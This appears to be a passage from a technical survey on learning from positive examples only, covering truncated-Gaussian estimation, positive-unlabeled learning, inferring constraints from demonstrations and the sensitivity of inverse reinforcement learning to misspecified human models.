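*Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012; conference version 2015) studies regions defined by formulas over n yes-or-no variables. The examples are solutions, the settings of the variables that make the formula true. The learner knows the type of formula and that every solution is equally likely. It must produce new settings from a distribution that differs from the uniform distribution over solutions by at most ε on any event.

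This is a stricter goal than a low error over all settings. If only one setting in a billion is a solution, guessing that there are no solutions gives almost no error, but that guess cannot be used to produce any. Substitutes drawn from all settings would also help little, because almost none would be close to being solutions. De and colleagues therefore first find a smaller set that contains nearly all the solutions and in which solutions are not too rare, then draw points from it to train a learner.

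For half-spaces, where a weighted sum of the variables must reach a threshold, their method takes time polynomial in n and 1/ε. For s-term DNF formulas, which are true when the variables match any one of s lists of required values, it takes n^O(log(s/ε)) time. The support of the learned distribution may still be slightly wrong. No efficient learner can distinguish a majority vote from a half-space that differs from it on a single setting of the variables.

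De and colleagues also proved that, if certain digital signature schemes are secure, no efficient method exists for 3-CNF formulas, which are lists of conditions that each require at least one of three variables to have a stated value. A method that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 avoids overgeneralization for these formulas. It starts with every possible condition on three variables and deletes each one that an example violates. It never deletes a condition of the true formula, so its guess is never too broad. The obstacle is producing new solutions, because even a correct formula may give no efficient way to produce random ones.

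*Learning CNF Formulas from Uniform Random Solutions* (2026) gives nearly tight bounds on how many solutions Valiant's method needs. The bounds rely on local uniformity, which means that a random solution is only slightly biased on any one variable. This holds when the conditions have suitable lengths and each variable appears in only a few of them. A small sample is then likely to include a solution that violates a given false condition. If the variables were independent and unbiased, one solution in eight would violate any given false condition on three variables. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible three-variable conditions, but 200 solutions would almost certainly eliminate all the false ones.

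### Gaussians with unknown parameters

Kontonis and colleagues assumed that the original distribution is a d-dimensional normal (Gaussian) distribution with unknown mean and covariance. The learner is given a lower bound on the share of points from this distribution that fall in the region, and a limit on the region's complexity. It must estimate both the Gaussian and the region.

Without a limit on the region's complexity, no finite sample is enough. If a line is divided into very narrow strips and part of each strip is hidden, with a larger part hidden at higher values, the remaining points from a Gaussian with mean 0.1 can look like draws from one with mean 0. Kontonis and colleagues proved that two clearly different Gaussians cannot have nearly the same distribution after truncation to any regions that each keep at least a fixed share of the points. The strips could therefore be detected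 from the exact truncated distribution, but a finite sample has too few points to detect them.

For regions with a finite VC dimension, they proved that about VC/ε + d²/ε² examples are enough to estimate the Gaussian to within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the share of samples kept. However, the method searches a grid of possible Gaussians whose size grows exponentially with d².

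Their faster algorithm requires a Gaussian with independent coordinates and an upper bound Γ on the region's Gaussian surface area, which is the standard Gaussian probability of a thin layer around the boundary divided by the layer's thickness. This surface area is at most about 0.4 for a half-space in any number of dimensions, but can grow as d^(1/4) for convex regions in d dimensions. The algorithm needs d^k examples, where k is proportional to Γ² and grows polynomially with 1/ε.

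1. Estimate ψ(x), the density of the examples divided by that of a standard Gaussian. The algorithm approximates ψ by a polynomial, whose coefficients it can estimate from averages over the examples.
2. Find the mean and covariance that explain how ψ varies inside the region. In one dimension with standard deviation 1, ψ(x) is proportional to exp(μx) inside the region and zero outside, so its growth reveals the mean μ.
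3. Divide out the effect of the estimated Gaussian, and keep the points where the result is above a threshold.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Learning Truncated Gaussians*, showed that algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data, as this one does, cannot avoid a power of d that grows with 1/ε. They shifted a Gaussian's mean by ε and removed the part inside a limited number of boxes, so that the low-order moments of what remained (the averages of low powers of the coordinates) matched those of a standard Gaussian. They placed this pattern in an unknown plane of a d-dimensional space. A learner with unlimited computing time would need only polynomially many examples.

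*Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) extended the approach to Gaussians with any covariance and to some other families, such as products of exponential distributions. The learner knows the family and a lower bound on the share of points that fall in the region, and polynomials must be able to approximate the region well. The learner estimates both the distribution's parameters and the region.

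Lee and colleagues draw substitute negatives from a distribution fitted to the truncated data. In the example of a normal distribution cut off at 1, the fitted curve has mean −0.29 and standard deviation 0.79. Of 500 substitutes, about 26 would lie above 1, where there are no real examples. Below 1, the 1,000 real examples would still outnumber the substitutes everywhere, so the boundary at 1 would again give the fewest errors. In other cases, substitutes may outnumber real examples in some places. They show that these places have a small total probability if the share of substitutes is small enough. The learner then uses the estimated region to correct its estimate of the distribution.

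When a half-space truncates a Gaussian, a learner can approximate the half-space in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The truncation makes the Gaussian asymmetric only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For example, removing the values above 1 from a standard normal distribution changes its skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, from 0 to −0.59. The learner finds this direction from the average cubed deviations from the mean, then places the boundary at the outermost example in that direction.

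*Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (2026) gives a faster method that needs about d²/ε² examples, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Just testing for truncation by a half-space can require at least on the order of d/ε examples, according to *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (2026).

### A rough reference instead of a known density

Some classes are learnable with no assumption about the original distribution. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) characterized these classes for learners that must answer with one of the candidates. The class must have finite VC dimension, and every sample must have a short list of candidates that contain it. Any point that the sample does not force into the region must lie in only a small share of the candidates on that list. The learner picks from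 the list at random, so its answer rarely includes any particular negative point. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) proved that, for one such class, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a learner could succeed without random choices.

Half-planes do not meet this condition, but a learner can still handle them with a rough idea of the original distribution. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the learner positive examples and unlabeled points from a reference distribution D. The original distribution D* is unknown, but the learner knows constants σ and q such that, for every region A,

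D*(A) ≤ D(A)^(1/q) / σ.

When q = 1, no region is more than 1/σ times as probable under D* as under the reference distribution D. The reference may also produce points that D* never would. For example, a researcher may have a list of genes that specialized studies have identified as causing disease, and use all known genes as the reference. If half the reference points come from D* and half from elsewhere, the condition holds with σ = 1/2.

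Under this assumption, a learner can achieve low error for every class with finite VC dimension. When q = 1, it needs about VC/ε² positive examples and as many reference points, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on σ and the confidence level. It estimates a region but does not need to estimate D*.

1. Choose the candidate that contains the fewest reference points while keeping nearly all the positive examples.
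2. Discard the reference points outside that candidate and choose again.
3. After enough rounds, guess the region that all the chosen candidates share.

Suppose the positive examples are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the reference points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the candidates are half-lines in either direction. The same positive examples result whether the true region is everything above −1 and the original source covers −2 to 1, or the true region is everything below 1 and the source covers −1 to 2.

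A learner restricted to half-lines would misclassify a third of the original points in at least one of these cases. The procedure above chooses one half-line in the first round and the other in the second, so it guesses the interval from −1 to 1, which has zero error in both cases. If an area contains reference points but no positive examples, either it lies outside the true region or the source rarely produces points there, so leaving it out adds little error.

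The basic procedure can be slow, but Lee and colleagues also give a faster version for regions that suitable polynomials can approximate, if the learner knows a lower bound on the share of points kept. Their *A Note on Non-Negative L₁-Approximating Polynomials* (2026) proves that polynomials of degree about Γ²/ε² are enough for regions with Gaussian surface area at most Γ, under a standard Gaussian reference. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for unions of intervals on a line under the same smoothness assumption. Mansouri and Ben-David's *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves lower bounds on the number of unlabeled points needed.

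A learner can have low error under the original distribution and still have the wrong boundary. In the half-line example, suppose the true region is everything above −1 and the source later produces points between 1 and 2. These points belong to the region, but the learner's guess excludes them all.

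## 2018 to 2026: learning constraints from demonstrations

A constraint is a set of states, actions or features that an expert never enters or uses, such as a closed road, speeds above a limit or the space occupied by an obstacle. It truncates the expert's trajectories much as an unknown region truncates a sample of points. To recognize a constraint, the learner needs to know where the expert would have gone without it.

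A learner that knows the expert's reward can infer the expert's constraints from demonstrations. Most research on learning constraints therefore gives the learner the reward, which inverse reinforcement learning usually tries to infer. We may know, for instance, that drivers want to save time but not which roads are closed to them.

### Cheaper trajectories that the expert did not take

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the expert follows the trajectory that minimizes an objective function while satisfying all the constraints. The learner is given this function, the start, the goal and a model of how the system moves. Any trajectory between the same two points with a lower objective value must therefore break an unknown constraint. The learner can use these trajectories as negative examples, although nobody labeled them.

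In the three-route example, where the routes have delays of 0, 1 and 2 minutes, a driver who takes the second route shows that the first is forbidden. The trip doesn't show whether the third is allowed, because the driver would prefer the second either way.

A trajectory that meets the task objective better than the demonstration must pass through at least one forbidden place, but this alone does not identify which one. Chou and colleagues narrow down the possibilities.

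1. Divide the space into cells, and mark every cell on a demonstration as safe.
2. Sample cheaper trajectories. Many of them change only a short stretch of a demonstration, so that only a few cells could be to blame.
3. Look for sets of forbidden cells that include at least one cell from every cheaper trajectory and none from any demonstration.
4. Report a cell as certainly forbidden if every such set contains it.

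A grid of 25 cells has about 33.5 million possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduces them to three. More demonstrations would not help, because no task on this grid has a lower-cost trajectory that passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

Chou and colleagues also proved that if the system moves at most a distance d in one step, their learner can be certain that a point is forbidden only if the point lies within d of the edge of the forbidden area. A trajectory that goes deeper also passes through forbidden points near the edge, and those points alone would explain why the expert avoided it.

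The method depends on how close the expert comes to the best safe trajectory. If a demonstration's cost may be up to 10 percent above the minimum, a trajectory with a slightly lower cost might also be safe. The learner can be sure that a trajectory is unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1.1.

### Task rules scored by likelihood

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) uses probabilities instead. Its learner looks for yes-or-no rules about whole trajectories, such as "do not recharge while wet".

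Suppose random actions satisfy a rule with probability u, and the expert satisfies it with probability s. The expert is modeled by the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories with success rate s. Under this distribution, each trajectory that satisfies the rule is s/u times as likely as it is under random actions, and each trajectory that breaks the rule is (1 − s)/(1 − u) times as likely.

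If all n demonstrations satisfy the rule, they are (1/u)^n times as likely under this model as under random behavior, where u is the probability that random behavior satisfies the rule. With five demonstrations, this factor is 32 if random actions satisfy the rule half the time and 100,000 if they satisfy it 10 percent of the time. If the demonstrations satisfy two rules and one is stricter, the stricter rule therefore scores at least as high. The learner can use this to skip many candidate rules.

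Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that already had rules to recharge and avoid lava. An operator gave five demonstrations to teach it another rule, that it must dry off before recharging if it has stepped in water. The learner picked this rule from 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, calculating u for only 172 of them.

The result depends heavily on which candidate rules are on the list. If the list had included "follow one of these five trajectories", that rule would have scored highest. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later adapted the approach to the causal-entropy model. Its algorithm's running time grows polynomially with episode length, whereas a naive version's would grow exponentially.

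### Banning what the expert would probably have done

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also score constraints by likelihood, but they compare the demonstrations to what an expert with a known reward would do. They use the maximum-entropy model, with the rationality parameter β included in the reward R.

Let Z(C) be the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all the trajectories ξ that a constraint C permits. An expert who obeys C then chooses trajectories with the probabilities

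P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

Because the learner knows R, every constraint C that permits all N independent demonstrations gives their likelihood the same numerator. Only the denominator, Z(C)^N, depends on C, so the learner maximizes the likelihood by choosing whichever of these constraints has the smallest Z(C).

Let q be the probability that an expert with no constraint would break C. Then Z(C) is 1 − q times the sum over all trajectories, so adding the constraint multiplies the likelihood by

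(1 / (1 − q))^N.

The best constraint is the one an unconstrained expert would have been most likely to break, because ruling something out raises the probability of everything that remains, as with the truncated density.

The table shows how strongly the driver's avoidance of one route in the three-route example suggests that the route is banned. The last row adds a fourth route with a reward of −10.

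| Route never used | Expected share of trips without a ban | Likelihood ratio in favor of a ban after 10 trips | Trips needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (0) | 66.5% | 57,000 | 7 |
| Second (−1) | 24.5% | 17 | 25 |
| Third (−2) | 9.0% | 2.6 | 74 |
| Fourth (−10) | 0.003% | 1.0003 | 229,000 |

A ban on a route the driver would rarely take anyway barely changes the driver's behavior, so it is hard to detect.

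The ratios also depend on β. If β is 2 instead of 1, ten trips that avoid the best route favor a ban on it by about 570 million to 1, while ten that avoid the third route favor a ban on it by only 1.2 to 1. If β is 0, the driver chooses at random, and ten trips that avoid any one of the three routes favor a ban on it by 58 to 1. A learner with the wrong value of β will misjudge the evidence even if it knows exactly how the routes compare.

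Some constraints cannot be distinguished. In the bridge example, closing either of the best route's two roads has the same effect on the driver's trips, so it is impossible to tell from any number of trips which road is closed. But if builders extend the first road to the destination, the driver can use it only if the second road is the closed one.

Like the 2008 maximum-entropy model, the formula is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome.

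### The ban on everything unseen

Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may ban any set of states and actions, the likelihood is always highest when it bans everything that does not appear in the demonstrations. Suppose the driver takes the second route on all ten trips. Banning the best route multiplies the likelihood by 57,000, but banning both other routes multiplies it by 1.3 million.

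Horning's learner could have made the same mistake by choosing a grammar that merely lists the sample. Horning prevented this with a prior that favors short grammars. A penalty on the number of bans would work similarly, but the learner would have to compare an enormous number of combinations of bans. The learner could instead consider only a short list of plausible constraints.

Scobee and Sastry instead start with bans on a single state, action or feature and add them one at a time.

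1. Discard every candidate that a demonstration violates.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate the share of expected trajectories that would violate it at least once.
3. Add the candidate with the largest share to the constraint.
4. Recalculate the expected trajectories under the new constraint and repeat.
5. Stop when the best remaining candidate would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

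This greedy method may miss the best combination of bans, but its first two bans remove at least 75 percent as much probability as the best possible pair would. For any larger number of bans, it removes at least 63 percent as much as the best set of that size.

The improvement in fit is the reduction in Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model. For a candidate constraint that would rule out a share q of the trajectories the model expects, it equals −ln(1 − q). With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry prefer, the learner accepts a constraint only if q is above about 9.5 percent.

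This test does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so it can ban open routes and miss closed ones. After a single trip on the second route, the learner would ban the best route, even though a driver with no constraint avoids it on a third of trips. The third route would then make up 27 percent of expected trips, so the learner would ban it too. Now suppose the third route really is closed and the driver uses the other two. Its expected share is 9.0 percent, so the learner would not ban it even after a million trips.

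### Tests on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry first tested their method in a simulated 9 by 9 grid. The agent moves from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and prefers short paths. The true constraints include forbidden cells, forbidden actions and a forbidden feature that certain cells produce.

The learner found constraints of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations, but it missed the constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a constraint.

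Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations each time. The share of inferred bans that were false fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data closely even though many of its bans were false, so a good fit is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

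In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry did not know the reward in advance, so they estimated one by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. They then divided the floor into squares one foot wide and looked for forbidden squares.

The learner detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor but banned only some of its squares, because the bans it had already added made people unlikely to reach the rest. It also banned three free squares. A lower threshold might have led it to ban the obstacle's remaining squares, but it could also have produced more false bans.

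### When the language theorems apply

When the reward is known, each constraint has its own assigned distribution over trajectories. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's theorem about lists of languages then applies under three conditions.

1. The possible constraints form a list, and the learner can compute which trajectories each one permits and how probable they are. To do this, it must know the reward, β and the effects of each action.
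2. The expert never breaks the true constraint and has some chance of taking every trajectory that it permits.
3. The demonstrations are independent draws from the maximum-entropy model under one of the constraints on the list.

A learner can then identify the set of permitted trajectories with probability one. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm lacks this guarantee because its threshold stays fixed. The learner in the theorem waits longer before it counts the absence of a rarer trajectory as evidence that the trajectory is forbidden.

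A perfectly optimal expert, like the one Chou and colleagues assume, does not satisfy the second condition. If the best route is open, this driver never takes the third, so the learner cannot find out whether the third is open too. In the maximum-entropy model, the expert sometimes makes worse choices, which eventually reveal everything the constraint permits.

If there are finitely many trajectories, the learner can succeed in the limit even without knowing the reward. Every permitted trajectory eventually appears, so a ban on everything unseen eventually becomes correct. Knowing the reward lets the learner calculate how many trips to observe before banning an unseen route. To keep the chance of wrongly banning an open route below 5 percent, it needs to observe 3 trips for the best route, 32 for the third and about 99,000 for the route with a reward of −10.

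If there are infinitely many trajectories, the reward can determine whether learning is possible. Suppose drivers circle a roundabout one or more times, and each lap has a reward of −ln 2 (about −0.69). With no limit on laps, each additional lap halves the probability, as in the running example with N. A rule that allows at most three laps leaves the set {1, 2, 3}. A learner that knows the reward can calculate how many demonstrations to observe without seeing a fourth lap before it concludes that there is a limit.

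If the reward can be any function of the number of laps, the drivers can follow any distribution p on the positive integers, because a reward of ln p(x) for x laps makes them follow p exactly. The learner then knows nothing about the distribution except its possible supports, so by Angluin's negative theorem, no learner can determine for every such reward whether there is a limit.

A partial assumption about the reward may be enough. If every lap lowers the reward by the same unknown amount, the learner can estimate that amount by comparing how often drivers make one lap with how often they make two. It can then work out how rare longer trips should be.

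### When the reward is also unknown

If the learner does not know the reward, it often cannot tell a forbidden route from one that the driver merely dislikes. Suppose a driver makes ten trips and never takes the route that seems best. The route may be closed, or the driver may dislike it and assign it a reward of −10 instead of 0. In the second case, the driver would avoid it on all ten trips 99.9 percent of the time, so the data fit both explanations almost equally well.

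The two explanations can lead to different predictions. If roadworks add 12 minutes to each of the other routes, their rewards fall to −13 and −14. A driver who only dislikes the first route would now take it 94 percent of the time, while a driver who is not allowed to use it still never would. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that a learned penalty may stop working when other rewards change.

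Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this problem in a simulated world with lava. They used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations that avoided the lava. An agent that maximized this reward avoided the lava in the original world. After they removed one charging tile, the agent maximizing the same reward crossed the lava to reach another.

A constraint can also prevent a learner from recovering the reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and a constraint keeps the expert from taking the better action more than 75 percent of the time. A learner that does not know about the constraint will infer that the rewards differ by about 1.1, the smallest difference compatible with the expert's behavior under the constraint. Without the constraint, the expert will take the better action 88 percent of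 the time, but the learner will still predict 75 percent.

A learner that knows the rewards can infer a limit of 75 percent. If it knows neither the rewards nor the rule, the same behavior could come from a reward difference of 1.1 with no limit, or from a difference of 2 or 20 with a limit.

If the limit were 95 percent, the rule would have no effect, and the expert would still take the better action 88 percent of the time. A learner that knows the rule could then infer the true difference of 2, but the demonstrations would contain no evidence that the rule exists.

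Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version of this result for constraints that limit an average cost. When the expert is exactly at a limit, potential shaping is no longer the only source of ambiguity in the reward. Adding any positive multiple of that limit's cost to a compatible reward also keeps the expert's behavior optimal. In the example, this raises the reward of the better action, which the rule prevents the expert from taking more often.

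### Larger problems and limited data

Listing bans one by one is impractical when states and actions are continuous, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to estimate the probability that an action is permitted in a given state. Their method is given the reward but does not need a model of how actions change the state.

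The learner alternates between finding a policy that earns a high reward under the current constraint and adjusting the network to give higher values to what the expert did and lower values to what this policy did. The policy's trajectories stand in for negative examples, much as the artificial points did in the last section. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the constraint small, which discourages the learner from banning everything unseen. They found that the learned constraints also worked for agents with different bodies or rewards.

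Some of the policy's trajectories may be safe and overlap with the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues explain that the network then receives conflicting training signals and may classify safe states as forbidden. They describe a 2024 method by Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard that first selects the trajectories most likely to be unsafe, then trains the classifier only on these and the demonstrations.

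Other methods in the survey address chance and limited data. A 2021 extension of Scobee and Sastry's approach handles random outcomes by treating an action as forbidden if it is too likely to lead to a forbidden state. Bayesian methods estimate a probability for each possible constraint instead of choosing just one. A 2024 method by Sriram Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues lets the user set a confidence level and aims to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one. It also helps the user decide when to stop collecting demonstrations, as in stochastic finite learning.

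Demonstrations of several tasks can reveal more than many demonstrations of one. If drivers with another destination would normally prefer the third route, ten of their trips that avoid it give much stronger evidence of a ban than the ratio of 2.6 above. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a multi-task method that searches for a constraint that best separates the states the expert visits from those a reward-seeking policy visits. The learner must know the reward for every task.

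Even with a known reward, several constraints may explain the demonstrations equally well. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes that researchers usually look for the smallest set of constraints that maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations. It also describes an alternative in which an action counts as safe to the extent that it falls within the distribution of the expert's demonstrations. This avoids choosing between constraints, but it can treat a safe action as unsafe because the expert had no reason to take it.

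### Learning rewards and constraints together

A few methods try to learn the cost function and the constraints together by restricting the form of each. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) assumes that the cost function has a known form with unknown parameters. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal, meaning that no small allowed change would improve them. The learner searches for cost and constraint parameters that would make every demonstration locally optimal. Under mild assumptions, it can also identify areas that are certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

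*X-MEN* (Ding and Xue, 2022) gives the learner the constraints and has it infer only the reward from demonstrations. The constraints can apply to a whole trajectory, for instance by requiring at least half of its states to lie in a certain area. In tests, every trajectory the method produced satisfied the constraints, while at least 60 percent of those from competing methods violated them.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where experts have different preferences but obey the same constraints. The learner is given the relevant features and the number of expert types, but not which expert produced which trajectory. It repeatedly assigns trajectories to types, estimates each type's reward weights, and adds bans on states that no expert has visited.

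In a small grid world, one type of expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten trajectories of each type, the learner recovered the main preferences and banned the water tiles. It also banned some ordinary tiles that neither type had any reason to visit. Over 50 runs, it found about 96 percent of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13 percent of the tiles it banned were actually allowed.

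When Shah and colleagues made the learner treat all the experts as one type, these figures were 94 and 14 percent. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the test provides little evidence that separating the types helps find constraints. The learner also gave water a negative reward for both types, although the ban alone would explain why nobody entered it. Because the experts were never free to enter water, their demonstrations cannot show how much they disliked it.

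*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) relies on the expert's optimality to make up for the missing negative examples, as Chou and colleagues did in 2018.

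## When the demonstrator is not the assumed source

A learner can calculate how strongly a missing route suggests a ban only if the demonstrations come from the expert it assumes. Suppose a driver with β = 2 makes ten trips in the three-route example, but the learner assumes that β is 0. The driver takes the third route on only 1.6 percent of trips, so there is an 85 percent chance that none of the ten trips use it. If none do, the learner will favor a ban on that route by about 58 to 1, although the correct ratio is 1.2 to 1.

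More trips usually make this worse before they make it better. After 50 trips, the third route has a 45 percent chance of still being missing, and if it is, the learner's ratio is about 640 million. The learner gives up the ban only when the driver takes that route, which happens after about 63 trips on average. A route with a reward of −10 would appear on about one trip in 560 million, so in practice the learner would never discover its mistake.

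Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju studied sources whose support matches none of the learner's candidates, whereas here the support matches one of them and only the assumed probabilities are wrong.

### Errors that do not matter when learning a reward

A wrong value of β does much less harm when the learner infers a reward instead of a constraint. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward that reproduces the expert's behavior under the learner's own model. One of their tests for a harmless error is whether this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

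Behavior depends only on the product βR, so a learner with the wrong β gets every reward wrong by the same factor, and the ranking is still correct. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the causal-entropy model, a wrong β is the only error that leaves the ranking correct. A learner that infers constraints treats the rewards as fixed, so it can't rescale them to compensate for a wrong β and may infer a ban instead.

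They found the same for the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value if the person acts optimally afterwards. But if the learner only needs to find the right optimal policies, this model can tolerate more error in its assumptions about behavior. It then works for anyone who takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. By contrast, a learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

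The same choices can imply different preferences under the causal-entropy and Boltzmann models. Suppose one door leads to a single path with a reward of 0, and another leads to a room with ten paths, each with a reward of −1. With β = 1, a Boltzmann agent takes the first door 73 percent of the time. A causal-entropy agent also values having a choice of paths, so it takes the second door 79 percent of the time. A learner who used the Boltzmann model to interpret this agent's choices would wrongly conclude that the ten paths are better.

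### Small errors with large effects

A wrong discount factor, or a wrong model of how actions change the state, can also change which policies seem optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even arbitrarily small errors of this kind can have large effects, though they had at first presumed otherwise. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, and any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward 0.5 or more from the true one.

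We can see why in the bridge example, where the best route consists of two roads with rewards of 0. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.90. To the learner, rewards of −900 and 1,000 then explain the driver's behavior just as well as 0 and 0, because −900 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. But with the driver's real discount factor, those rewards total −10, which would make the best route the worst of the three.

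The effect is large because the two rewards are huge and almost cancel out. If all rewards were between -10 and 10, the same error would change the route's value by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is among those allowed.

Mistaken beliefs about the results of actions have a similar effect if the reward depends on where a move ends. Suppose an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and is equally likely to go right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A learner that wrongly believes the floor is not slippery would expect moving right to earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

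Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behavior can reverse the inferred preferences. With β = 1 and two routes whose rewards differ by 0.01, a driver takes the better one 50.25 percent of the time. A driver with the opposite preference would take that same route 49.75 percent of the time, and telling the two drivers apart with 95 percent confidence would take about 108,000 trips. Choosing the wrong route would reduce the driver's reward by only 0.01 per trip. But requiring the rewards to be large would not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make rewards large without affecting the driver's choices.

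### When the damage is limited

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a bad case. Suppose someone choosing a number between 0 and 1 picks 1, and the learner infers a preference for high numbers. The person actually prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the learner's model of the person's behavior is almost exactly right overall, but the inferred reward is completely wrong. When actions are continuous, they can construct such a person for any set of demonstrations. They consider such people unlikely, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the learner happens to see.

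They then prove a bound for strongly log-concave models, in which the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least some constant c > 0 as the reward's parameters change. For these models, the average squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's behavior and the model's prediction for the true reward.

With enough data, the learner chooses the reward whose predictions are closest to the person's behavior. If the learner's model of the person is nearly right, the true reward also fits well. Under strong log-concavity, the fit worsens quickly as the reward moves away from the chosen one, so the true reward must be close to it.

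The bound is tighter when c is larger. In the three-route example, if the weight on delay is the only unknown, c is the smallest variance in delay that the model predicts for any allowed weight. If the weight must lie between −2 and 0, c is about 0.16, and a divergence of 0.001 limits the error to at most about 0.11. If the weight can be as low as −10, c falls to about 0.000045, and the bound for the same divergence rises to 6.6, which is almost useless. At weights near −10, the driver nearly always takes the first route, so the data provide little information about the exact weight.

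The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of values.

Hong and colleagues tested how error in the model of the demonstrator relates to error in what the learner infers. They used simulations and data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model came closer to the players' real behavior.

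In each of these tests, the learner had to infer only one number. Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which they say is rarely true in practice. They also object that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong log-concavity should hold. Skalse and Abate's own negative results allow almost any reward, including the carefully balanced ones above. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that a learner can tolerate a slightly wrong model only if something else narrows down the possible rewards.

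### Learning the goal and the planner together

No simple model of people is quite right, so a learner might try to infer both how someone makes decisions and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough for this. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy. Any reward is compatible with any behavior, because the planner might ignore the reward and always produce that behavior.

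Learners often deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, as Horning's did. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner ignores the reward.
- Whatever the person does has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Whatever the person does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

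Here, a pair's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes its planner and reward. Any pair that explains the behavior can be used to compute it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. Each of the three absurd pairs needs only a few more instructions than that, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it adds almost nothing to the length either. For example, a driver with rewards of 0, −1 and −2 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 who prefers lower rewards (β = −1). Observing more trips, or the same driver in other environments, cannot distinguish these explanations.

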